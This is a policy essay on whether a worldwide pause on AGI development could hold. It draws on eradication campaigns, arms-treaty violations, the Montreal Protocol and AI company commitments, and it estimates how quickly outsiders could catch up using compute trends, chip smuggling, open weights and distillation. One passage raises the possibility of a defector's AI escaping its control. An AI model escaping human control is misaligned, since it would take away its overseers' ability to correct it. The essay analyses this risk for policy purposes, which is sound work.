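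The smallpox eradication campaign cost about $23 million a year from 1967 to 1979. Donors paid $98 million in total and the affected countries paid $200 million. *The cost-effectiveness of an eradication programme in the end game* estimates the benefits at about $1.07 billion a year, enough to recover the whole cost in a little over three months. Nobody gained by keeping the disease, yet Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, found that the campaign had trouble raising money even though its benefits exceeded its costs by more than 400 to 1. According to the official history, quoted in *Smallpox and Global Governance*, success was uncertain even in the last years before the final cases.

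Nobody has caught smallpox naturally since 1977. In 1978 the virus killed a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still keep official stocks. In 2017 a Canadian team announced that it had built horsepox, a related virus, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. Eradication did not remove the knowledge of how to make such a virus, and that knowledge is getting cheaper to use.

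Resistance in the last few places can hold up a worldwide effort, as it has with polio. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership of WHO, UNICEF and others, began in 1988, when polio paralysed about 350,000 people a year, and originally aimed to finish by 2000. It came close in 2021 but then lost ground. WHO (2026) counted 33 cases of wild polio in 2018, 176 in 2019, 140 in 2020, 6 in 2021, 30 in 2022, 12 in 2023, 99 in 2024 and 52 in 2025. Most infections cause no paralysis, so the virus can spread for months before anyone notices.

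Only Afghanistan and Pakistan still have endemic wild polio, and they had planned to stop transmission by June 2026. Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) put the Afghan total for the year at 42 by 23 October, double the figure for all of 2025. Afghan officials blamed the return of large numbers of refugees from Pakistan. Pakistan had 31 cases in 2025 and had reported 11 in 2026 by the end of November, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026* (2026). GPEI's *Polio This Week* (2026) listed nine a few days earlier. Pakistan's own figure brings the two countries' total for 2026 to at least 53, already more than in all of 2025.

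The two countries account for a third of the programme's 2026 budget, $262 million out of $786 million (GPEI, 2025). That is about $5 million for each reported case, but the money pays for preventing cases, and Pakistan's December campaign alone aims to reach 45 million children. Another $300 million is for outbreaks elsewhere. Most of these involve strains descended from the weakened virus in the oral vaccine, which can regain the ability to cause paralysis where few children are immune. The outbreaks also tend to occur in places with weak or divided governments. In northern Yemen, the authorities blocked shipments of test samples for nine months.

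Costs rise towards the end of a vaccination programme because the people who are easiest to reach are vaccinated first. *From cervical cancer elimination to eradication of vaccine-type human papillomavirus* cites a study of measles in which vaccinating a child cost about $1 before the programme expanded, and $27 in Ethiopia and $38 in Bangladesh once it had to reach remote families. For polio, some of the remaining obstacles are political, and extra money cannot remove them. The Afghan authorities ban house-to-house vaccination, and in the south female community workers may not take part. Donors are also getting tired. GPEI's 2026 budget is 29% below that of 2025, even though its *Meeting minutes of the Polio Oversight Board* (2025) record $1.9 billion in pledges, about $1.2 billion of it new.

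### Secret weapons programmes

Arms treaties are closer to AGI restraint than eradication is, because they also involve mutual restraint. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, allows five states to have nuclear weapons and forbids all other members from acquiring them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. South Africa built six bombs while outside the treaty, dismantled them and joined in 1991.

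North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 international inspectors found that it had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. It announced its withdrawal in March 1993, suspended the withdrawal a day before it took effect, and in January 2003 became the first state to leave. It tested a bomb in October 2006. The inspectors had given about 14 years' warning, but other governments failed to prevent the test.

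Several other members broke the rules without getting a bomb. The governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, found Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria in breach between 1991 and 2011. Wars, air strikes, sanctions and bargains stopped some of these programmes before they could produce a weapon.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union, one of the three states that kept the treaty's official documents, expanded a secret programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. The United States voiced suspicions in 1980, but Western governments learned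 the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, provides for inspections. Syria joined in October 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds. International investigators later found that government forces dropped chlorine on the town of Talmenes in April 2014, six months after Syria joined. A sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in 2017 killed more than 80 people, so Syria had either kept some of its stockpile or made more.

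The table gives approximate times between the start of a violation and its exposure.

| Violation | Began | Exposed | Hidden for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 1975, when the ban took effect | 1989, by a defector | 14 years |
| Iraqi nuclear programme | early 1980s | 1991, after a war | about 10 years |
| Iranian enrichment work | 1985 | 2002, by an opposition group | 17 years |
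| North Korean plutonium | about 1989 | 1992, by inspectors | 3 years |
| Syrian chlorine attacks | April 2014 | September 2014 (blame assigned in 2016) | 5 months |

People quickly notice when a weapon is used, but preparation can stay hidden for a decade or more, and an AGI project would consist almost entirely of preparation.

None of these violations caused a worldwide catastrophe, but the treaties had little to do with that. A North Korean bomb is dangerous, but other states can deter North Korea from using it. Chlorine and sarin kill people near the place of release and then disperse. Anthrax rarely passes from one person to another, and at Sverdlovsk the wind carried most of the spores away from the city centre.

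The Soviet programme came closest to being an exception. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of its civilian arm, later said that it had produced smallpox virus by the tonne. If he was right, the country that had proposed eradicating smallpox was stockpiling it as a weapon when most of the world had stopped vaccinating. Soviet leaders never used the virus, and no escape started a lasting epidemic. The Soviet Union had violated a worldwide ban, and the world survived because the violator was careful enough and did not want a pandemic. The same care and motives would offer little reassurance if a defector's AI could escape its control.

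### States that leave openly

A state can also withdraw legally, which at least gives the others notice. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted about 1,550 withdrawals from some 5,400 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. If the average treaty had existed for 25 years by then, this is about one withdrawal per 88 treaty-years, or 1.1% a year. Many of these exits were harmless, such as leaving an old labour convention to join its replacement. But most of the treaties required much less of their members than a ban on a valuable weapon would.

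Arms agreements have done badly since 2019:

| Agreement | Exit or expiry | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty on medium-range missiles | The United States left in August 2019, accusing Russia of violations | Nothing. Russia ended its own moratorium in August 2025 |
| Open Skies Treaty on observation flights | The United States left in November 2020 and Russia in December 2021 | In force among the other members |
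| Treaty on conventional forces in Europe | Russia left in November 2023 | NATO members suspended their participation |
| Convention on cluster munitions | Lithuania left in March 2025 | In force for more than 100 states |
| Landmine convention | Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026 | In force for about 160 states |
| New START on long-range nuclear weapons | Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 | No successor treaty was ready when it expired |

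The landmine convention shows that an average exit rate can be misleading. From 1999 to early 2026, it had five exits in roughly 4,000 state-years of membership, so a member's average chance of leaving in a given year was about 1 in 800. If the exits had been independent, one would have happened about every five years. Instead, nobody left for almost 27 years, and then five states left within eight weeks. All five border Russia and cited the threat from it as their reason. An observer in 2021 could have concluded from two decades without a withdrawal that the convention was very secure.

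Worsening relations between Russia and the West caused most of the exits in the table. New START also had a fixed end date, and the two governments had already used the one extension it allowed, so restraint could lapse without either of them deciding to break it.

### Why the Montreal Protocol held

The most successful agreement of this kind is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has joined it. In his book *Environment and Statecraft*, Barrett argues that this happened because the agreement's trade measures changed what each country stood to gain. Members could not trade CFCs, or certain products containing them, with countries outside the agreement.

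As a simplified example, suppose there are 100 similar countries, giving up CFCs costs each of them 10, and trade in the affected goods is worth 0.2 per trading partner. Members and outsiders don't trade with each other. If 60 of the other 99 countries have joined, a country that joins gets 12 from trade and pays 10, for a net gain of 2. If it stays out, it can trade with the other 39 and gets 7.8, so it stays out. If 80 have joined, joining yields 6 and staying out only 3.8. The tipping point is 75 other members. With fewer, a member does better by leaving, and with 75 or more, an outsider does better by joining.

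Trade measures therefore turned a free-riding problem into a coordination problem, in which countries would want to join once enough others had. The protocol took effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption, which reduced the risk of joining early and being left almost alone. From 1990 a fund also paid developing countries' extra costs. The threat of losing trade worked so well that members rarely had to carry it out.

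It also helped that chemical companies were developing substitutes, and some stood to profit from selling them. For a rich country like the United States, the expected reduction in skin cancer was worth more than the cost of giving up CFCs, even if other countries did little. Ozone protection also follows the summation rule, so a few violators could slow the recovery but not prevent it.

A large violation came to light in 2018, when atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012. Scientists used measurements in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, where factories were using the chemical to make insulating foam. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019. The violation had lasted about six years before anyone announced it. The ozone layer could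 absorb the damage, but under a strict weakest-link rule the same violation would have defeated the agreement.

### Promises by scientists and AI companies

Restraint that rests on professional norms or company policy has a shorter record. In July 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers apparently observed the halt until February 1975, when participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules. The halt was easier to keep because it lasted only seven months, involved a small community and ended with permission to resume work.

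An open-ended norm against creating gene-edited babies did less well. In December 2015 an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to create them before the safety problems had been solved. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of edited twins. His small team, working mostly in secret, had ended worldwide restraint after three years, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Other scientists condemned the experiment and few seem to have copied it, so the norm partly recovered. That was possible because the harm was confined to a few children.

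Anthropic committed in September 2023 to pause training if its AI models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026, after 29 months. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors continued. Under the revised policy, the company would consider a delay mainly if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. *The Next Web* reported that in November 2026 critics organised by the Center for AI Safety cited the change in a public statement against the company. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

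Kaplan's reason is the weakest-link argument, made by one of the participants. The promise failed before anyone had built a prohibited system, so its failure did not end worldwide restraint. The company could still hold back without it, and did so nine months later when it delayed pretraining. But the episode suggests that a company's commitment may last only until keeping it seems to put the company at a disadvantage.

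### A rough yearly rate

Dividing the number of failures by the number of years gives a crude estimate of the yearly failure rate. The counts below run to the end of 2025 and include only well-established cases.

| What counts as failure | Years | Failures | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| An NPT member breaks its inspection obligations | 56 | 6 | 11% |
| Any state, member or not, builds its first nuclear weapon (India, South Africa, Pakistan, North Korea) | 56 | 4 | 7% |
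| An NPT member leaves and builds a nuclear weapon | 56 | 1 | 2% |
| A member runs a very large biological weapons programme | 51 | 1 | 2% |
| A member repeatedly uses chemical weapons in war | 29 | 1 | 3% |
| Large-scale illegal production under the Montreal Protocol | 37 | 1 | 3% |

Without the first row, which counts attempts as well as successes, the failure rates range from about 2% to 7% a year. If every such failure were fatal, the survival formula would give restraint a 36% chance of lasting 50 years at the lower rate and a 3% chance at the higher one. If only one failure in ten were fatal, those chances would be 90% and 70%. These cases give almost no evidence about what share of failures in AGI restraint would be fatal.

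The rates are also very uncertain. A single failure in 56 years is statistically compatible with any yearly rate from about 0.05% to 10%. Changing the definition of failure changes the rate several-fold, as the three nuclear rows show. The biological figure is especially generous, because the Soviet programme was already running when the convention took effect, so on a strict reading the ban was broken from the first day.

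The historical record is biased in both directions. Historians can count only the violations that came to light, so the true rate is higher than the recorded one. But failures attract more attention than compliance, which makes restraint look less common than it is. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. By the end of 2025 nine had them, and countries such as Sweden, Brazil and South Korea had given up programmes or serious plans. Most states able to build a bomb have refrained for more than half a century.

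States have also tended to ban things they could manage without. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, when it already had a large nuclear arsenal, and the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine convention. A nuclear weapon earns no revenue, and CFCs had substitutes. AGI could bring its builder enormous profits as well as military power, and a developer gets part of the reward at every step towards it. For these reasons, a failure rate drawn from these cases is more likely to be too low than too high for AGI. But a government that expected to destroy itself by building AGI would have a reason for restraint that the Soviet Union, North Korea and Syria lacked when they broke their treaties.

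## Does the concentration of computing power limit who could defect?

Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty could not have built a nuclear bomb if they had tried, so the treaty's success depended on the minority that could. AGI restraint likewise depends only on capable actors, those with enough computing power, knowledge and people to build a prohibited system. If K(t) is the set of capable actors in year t, the weakest-link rule becomes

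X(t) = min xᵢ, taken over every actor i in K(t).

As the laboratory games suggest, the minimum is probably much higher if K contains two or three governments than if it contains three hundred companies.

Computing power, or compute, is the easiest of the three requirements to count. Let R(t) be the compute that a prohibited system requires at time t. An actor can belong to K only if it has at least R(t). More actors meet this requirement as chips spread and as better methods lower R(t), so their number can grow even if nobody buys another chip.

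### Who has the compute in 2026

Researchers measure AI compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would give the same performance. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million and reports that it has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

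A few companies own most of it. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The companies that develop the leading models are partly different ones, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five of them were using in December 2025:

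| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

All five are American or have American owners. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that a lot of compute lies outside the top developers. So a defector could rent a data centre instead of building one, if a cloud company let it. But the largest cloud companies are all under US jurisdiction.

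Chinese developers have much less computing power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) examines Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye used the cooling units visible in satellite images to work out how much electricity the chips inside could use, then combined this with Huawei's chip sales. They estimate that Horinger has the capacity of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. Of the other Chinese sites they reviewed in depth, only two are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

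A single site doesn't show what a whole country could do, though. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies China had about two million, slightly more than OpenAI was using at the time. Many firms hold these chips and need them to serve customers. A Chinese company that defected alone would start far behind the leaders, but if the Chinese government pooled the country's chips, it would have about as much compute as a leading American developer had a year ago.

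Newcomers would struggle to make their own chips, because very few companies supply the machines and parts. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that these chips need. Carlsmith sees this supply chain as an important source of leverage for anyone trying to restrain AI development. This leverage is stronger against newcomers than against those who already own chips, because chips keep running for years.

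Newcomers also need a great deal of money. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These sums cover experiments and serving customers as well as training, and developers seldom publish the cost of a single training run. As a rough estimate, a run that used all of Colossus 2, or about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, for 100 days would cost about $5.3 billion at a rental price of $2 per H100-equivalent per hour. Horinger would need almost four years to do the same work.

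### How long an outsider needs to catch up

Suppose the leading developers stop at their present level, and an outsider has a fraction f of the compute behind their best model. The outsider can match that model once better methods have cut the required compute to a fraction f of what it was. If the requirement halves every H months, this takes

t = H × log₂(1/f).

In 2024 Ho and co-authors studied hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that H was about 8 months. At that rate, an outsider with 10% of the leader's compute has to wait 3.3 halvings, or 2.2 years, and an outsider with 1% has to wait 4.4 years. A run that once cost $5.3 billion would cost $53 million after 4.4 years and about $5 million after 6.6 years.

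In an ordinary race, an outsider would have to catch up with leaders who keep advancing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth in compute for the largest training runs at a factor of about 5 a year, and the improvement in methods at a factor of 2 to 6 a year. If the leaders hold back, they stop advancing, and the outsider can catch up.

The calculation also assumes that the outsider never gets more chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows by about 1.3 times a year. If the outsider had a fixed yearly budget instead of a fixed stock of chips, the two waits would shrink to 1.8 and 3.5 years. If it doubled its stock every year, the waits would be 1.3 and 2.7 years.

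Most newer estimates show faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) placed models on a common capability scale and found that the compute needed for a given level fell about sixfold a year, or about ninefold (range 3 to 40) among the models with the most efficient methods. Anson Ho, who also led the 2024 study, gives a best guess of tenfold a year in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His guess includes post-training, which the 2024 estimate left out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found a 16-fold or 60-fold annual fall, depending on the averaging method.

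The table converts these rates into waiting times for an outsider with a fixed stock of chips. The slowest estimate comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which extrapolated from small-scale experiments to much larger training runs. Ho converted the result into a yearly rate.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in required compute | Wait with 10% of the leader's compute | Wait with 1% |
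|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.2-fold | 2.9 years | 5.7 years |
| Ho and co-authors, 2024 | 2.8-fold | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main estimate | 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess in 2026 | 10-fold | 1.0 years | 2.0 years |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

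All these rates are very uncertain. Ho's 80% interval runs from 2-fold to 50-fold a year, so an outsider with 1% of the leader's compute might need from 1.2 to 6.6 years.

MIRI's figures are high partly because they measure how fast later developers reach a level that someone else has already reached. Those developers know the level is attainable, and they can train on the earlier model's output. This is the relevant rate for a defector trying to catch up with leaders who have stopped advancing. For each of a series of benchmark scores, MIRI looked at how quickly the least compute used by any model to reach that score had fallen. The results ranged from about 2-fold a year at one score to 30,000-fold at another, which one critic took as a sign that the method is unreliable.

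Commenters on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* added that developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, and that reasoning models need less training compute because they use more when they answer. The critic also suspected that two models, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, were driving the result, because their developers had made up for inefficient methods with extra compute. Without those two, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic forecast that the compute needed for one high benchmark score would fall nearly 13-fold over the following year. At that rate, an outsider with 10% of the leader's compute would catch up on benchmarks in about 11 months.

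The wait could also be longer. The 2024 study assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Ho reports Parker Whitfill's argument that this assumption could distort the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. The 2.2-year wait would then become about 20 years.

### What would slow the outsider down

Some of the measured progress might stop if the leaders stopped. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. After adding estimates from other studies, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency at small scale, far less than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues inferred for 2012 to 2023. Most of the difference seems to come from inventions that help more at larger scale.

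The clearest case is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design, the LSTM. In these experiments it cut the required compute by a factor of 6 in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations), and by a factor of 26 in runs 30 times as large. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the size of leading 2023 models, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data accounted for 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

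An outsider with little compute therefore gets less out of each invention than the leaders do. It also cannot close the gap with methods the leaders already used in their frozen models, so it has to wait for new methods or better data. If much of past progress came from running the same few methods at ever larger scale, progress would slow once training runs stopped growing.

The evidence for this is thin. The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the conclusions concern models trained with about 10²³. The experiments did not cover post-training, and the researchers relied on other people's estimates for the effect of better data. Ho thinks data explains a large share of recent progress, since capabilities kept rising over the year before the essay without much growth in training compute. A small developer may be able to use better data just as well as a large one.

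A halt in hardware would also slow the discovery of new methods, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. The AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, gives a sense of how much. With the settings preferred by Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, it forecasts an "automated coder", an AI that can do all of an AI company's programming, in 2030 and superintelligence 1.33 years later. In one run, compute for training and experiments stopped growing at the start of 2027. The automated coder then arrived in 2039, and superintelligence took well over five more years.

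That result depends on how much of the growth in research effort the model attributes to compute and how much to researchers. The model assumes that compute for experiments is now tripling every year and the human workforce doubling, with both slowing by 2030. Ten times as much experimental compute raises research effort about 2.5-fold, whereas a hundred times as many programmers only doubles it. On these assumptions, about 70% of the growth in research effort comes from compute. Without growth in compute, progress in methods gradually falls to about 30% of its normal rate. The model also assumes that researchers keep working and can use all existing chips, so a ban that also restricted research would have a larger effect.

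The length of the delay depends heavily on when compute stops growing. A stop in 2029 instead of 2027 would delay the automated coder by only about a year, to March 2031, because developers would already have accumulated most of the chips they needed.

The run models how fast the leaders reach a new level, but the same slowdown would apply to an outsider catching up with an old one. At 30% of the normal rate, an 8-month halving time becomes 27 months, so an outsider with 10% of the leader's compute would wait 7.4 years, and one with 1% would wait 14.8. With Ho's faster guess of tenfold a year, the waits would be 3.3 and 6.7 years. The real waits would be somewhat shorter, since the slowdown takes years to reach full strength.

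Compute is also only one of the three requirements. The formula assumes that new methods reach the outsider as soon as someone discovers them. If the leaders kept their best methods secret during a pause and no one stole them, the outsider would have to rediscover them with fewer people and chips.

### Shortcuts

A defector could skip pretraining by starting from a model whose developer has published its weights, which nobody can recall once people have copied them. If pretraining makes up 90% of the compute that a prohibited system requires, the defector needs only the other 10%. At the 8-month halving time, the compute requirement would otherwise take 2.2 years to fall that far. The saving would be larger if, as Larsen and colleagues find plausible, existing pretrained models need only more post-training to match top human researchers.

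Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's output, has a similar effect. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. But distillation mainly reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities and does little to help a developer go beyond the best model available. It could help others quickly reproduce a prohibited system once one existed, which is a reason to begin restraint before anyone has built one.

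AI can also speed up the search for better methods. As one sign of this, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex programming tool completed very demanding pieces of code on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. If AI doubled the speed of progress in methods, every wait in the table would halve. Defectors would also have this help during a pause that left today's models in use. The speedup is limited, however, because AI researchers also need compute for their experiments. In the AI Futures Model, extra programming labour alone can never raise research effort more than 15-fold. Phil Trammell, writing for Epoch AI, argues that even millions of AI researchers might be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work and combining the results.

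An outsider could make up for some of its missing compute by training for longer. With 10% of the leader's compute, it could train for a year instead of 100 days, and would then need methods 2.7 times as efficient as the leader's rather than 10 times. If the compute required halves every 8 months, it would finish about six months sooner than if it waited for the 10-fold improvement and then trained for 100 days.

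Several smaller data centres might also do the work of one large one. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, an article by the data-centre services company Introl, describes a network connecting 40 Chinese cities that is supposed to reach 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. Training a large model over such a network is difficult because the chips have to exchange results constantly. If the figure holds for training, China could use much of its compute to train one model without a site the size of Colossus 2, and Horinger's 7% would be a poor measure of how far behind China is.

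### More chips for China

Smuggling has already added a good deal to China's compute. Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled in through 2025, and the median of 660,000 would fill eight sites like Horinger. Part of the evidence comes from trade records, in which China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 but Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports. As Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* notes, the smuggling estimates leave out chips that Chinese customers rent abroad, which American rules generally allow. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts these rentals at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

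Governments can open or close these routes. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that in November 2026 the US government and American AI companies moved to block smuggled chips, foreign rentals and distillation all at once. Legal exports could instead expand China's access to compute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

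China's own chips are a slower route to computing power. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Memory is the main constraint. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but by then each unit of Nvidia's memory will support nine times as much compute as Huawei's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's. Chinese developers also prefer Western chips for training because the software for Chinese ones is less reliable, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

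For now, Huawei's chips are not making new actors in other countries capable of defecting either. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company has put off selling them worldwide. This could change in the 2030s. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share of world compute will rise from about 11% to about 15% by 2031, and a commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China could overtake the United States after 2030 if it learns to make EUV machines.

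These comparisons with Nvidia can be misleading under a policy of restraint, because they measure relative compute, which matters in a race. Once the leaders have stopped, an outsider only has to reach a fixed level of capability, and the compute needed for that keeps falling. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output could fall to about 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Yet Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Horinger site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. If a training run needed all of Colossus 2 in August 2026, and the requirement then halved every 8 months, Horinger could carry out an equivalent run from about August 2028, even if Huawei had fallen further behind Nvidia by then.

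### From a few capable actors to many

So far, the outsider has only been trying to match the leaders' best model. A prohibited system that nobody has built yet may require much more compute. If it needs ten times as much as that model, then at the 8-month halving time the leaders could build it after 2.2 years without buying more chips, an outsider with 10% of their compute after 4.4 years, and one with 1% after 6.6 years. The actors with the most compute would therefore join K first, and they are also the hardest for others to stop.

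Smaller actors would follow, and their number could grow quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold fall in the required compute multiplies the number of actors who could defect by five. Starting with 5, there would be 25 after 2.2 years and 125 after 4.4. If every actor had the same small yearly risk of defecting, the total risk would double about every 11 months. In the earlier example of a rising hazard rate, the risk doubled only every five years, and restraint still had an 84% chance of failing within 40 years. To keep the growth that slow, the required compute could halve only every three and a half years, rather than every 27 months as derived from the AI Futures Model run.

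Risk would probably grow less steeply than this, because the newcomers would be weaker than the first members. Many would lack skilled researchers, and the leading powers could stop a small company more easily than they could stop each other. Limits on compute can also tighten as methods improve, although inspectors then have to watch more data centres, including smaller ones.

People who agree on most of the facts disagree about how much time this leaves. In the discussion where the AI Futures Model run appeared, one participant had guessed that stopping hardware growth would slow progress to about a quarter of its normal speed, which is close to the model's result. Another expected that even ending chip production worldwide would multiply the time available by only 1.3 to 3, because enough chips already exist. Some participants thought that a single computer would eventually be enough to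 train a dangerous system. A more hopeful reply was that discovering how to build such a system may take far more compute than reproducing it, so the world might not find the missing methods for a long time if data centres stopped growing.

Carlsmith thinks even limited or temporary success at restraint would be worthwhile, and that more thorough success is possible. He also worries about "overhangs", progress that builds up during a pause and then arrives all at once. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halved every 8 months, then after 4.4 years a leader that still had all its chips could train a model that would have taken 100 times as much compute at the start. A leader's defection would therefore become more dangerous while smaller actors were catching up with the old frontier.

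Concentration makes AGI restraint a problem for a small group, the American and Chinese governments and a few companies they can regulate. If methods keep improving at the rates in most of these estimates, outsiders with 1% to 10% of the leaders' compute would match a frozen frontier within about one to six years. If a halt in hardware slowed research as much as the AI Futures Model implies, they might need three to fifteen years. Concentrated compute could sustain restraint for decades only if algorithmic progress slowed much more than that, or if the original group could stop a growing number of newcomers from using their own compute.

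## Can the leading powers keep everyone else to the agreement?

The United States and China could both hold back and still fail to prevent AGI if someone else went ahead. If only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). If both countries paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next-closest actor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

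Stopping a defector is easier than restraint in one respect, because restraint requires every capable actor to hold back, while one able state may be enough to stop an actor that doesn't. Enforcement can therefore follow the best-shot rule, and the weakest link is then the least restrained actor that nobody can or will stop. Suppose three states watch for secret projects, and each independently has a 60% chance of finding and stopping any given one. A defector would get past all three about 6% of the time, compared with 40% if one state watched alone.

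Hirshleifer found that free-riding is worst for best-shot goods, because each contributor hopes that another will do the job. Suppose each state gains 50 if a defector is stopped, and whichever state stops it loses 20. Any of them would act if it were the only one able to, but each would rather leave it to another. If the states all reason alike and cannot coordinate, the chance that nobody acts is 16% with two possible enforcers and 32% with five. An agreement that assigns the task in advance would remove this problem.

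Adding enforcers also raises the risk of a mistake. If each of the three states has an independent 5% chance per year of taking a harmless project for a prohibited one, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 14%. This is the unilateralist's curse again, but here the rash act is an attack on someone else's data centre.

### Paying the reluctant

Enforcers can also pay reluctant states to hold back. Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, study when such deals last. In their model, each player first decides whether to join a coalition. The coalition then works out the level of the good that would maximise its members' combined payoff, each outsider works out the level it would like for itself, and everyone ends up at the lowest of these levels. A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain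 by joining.

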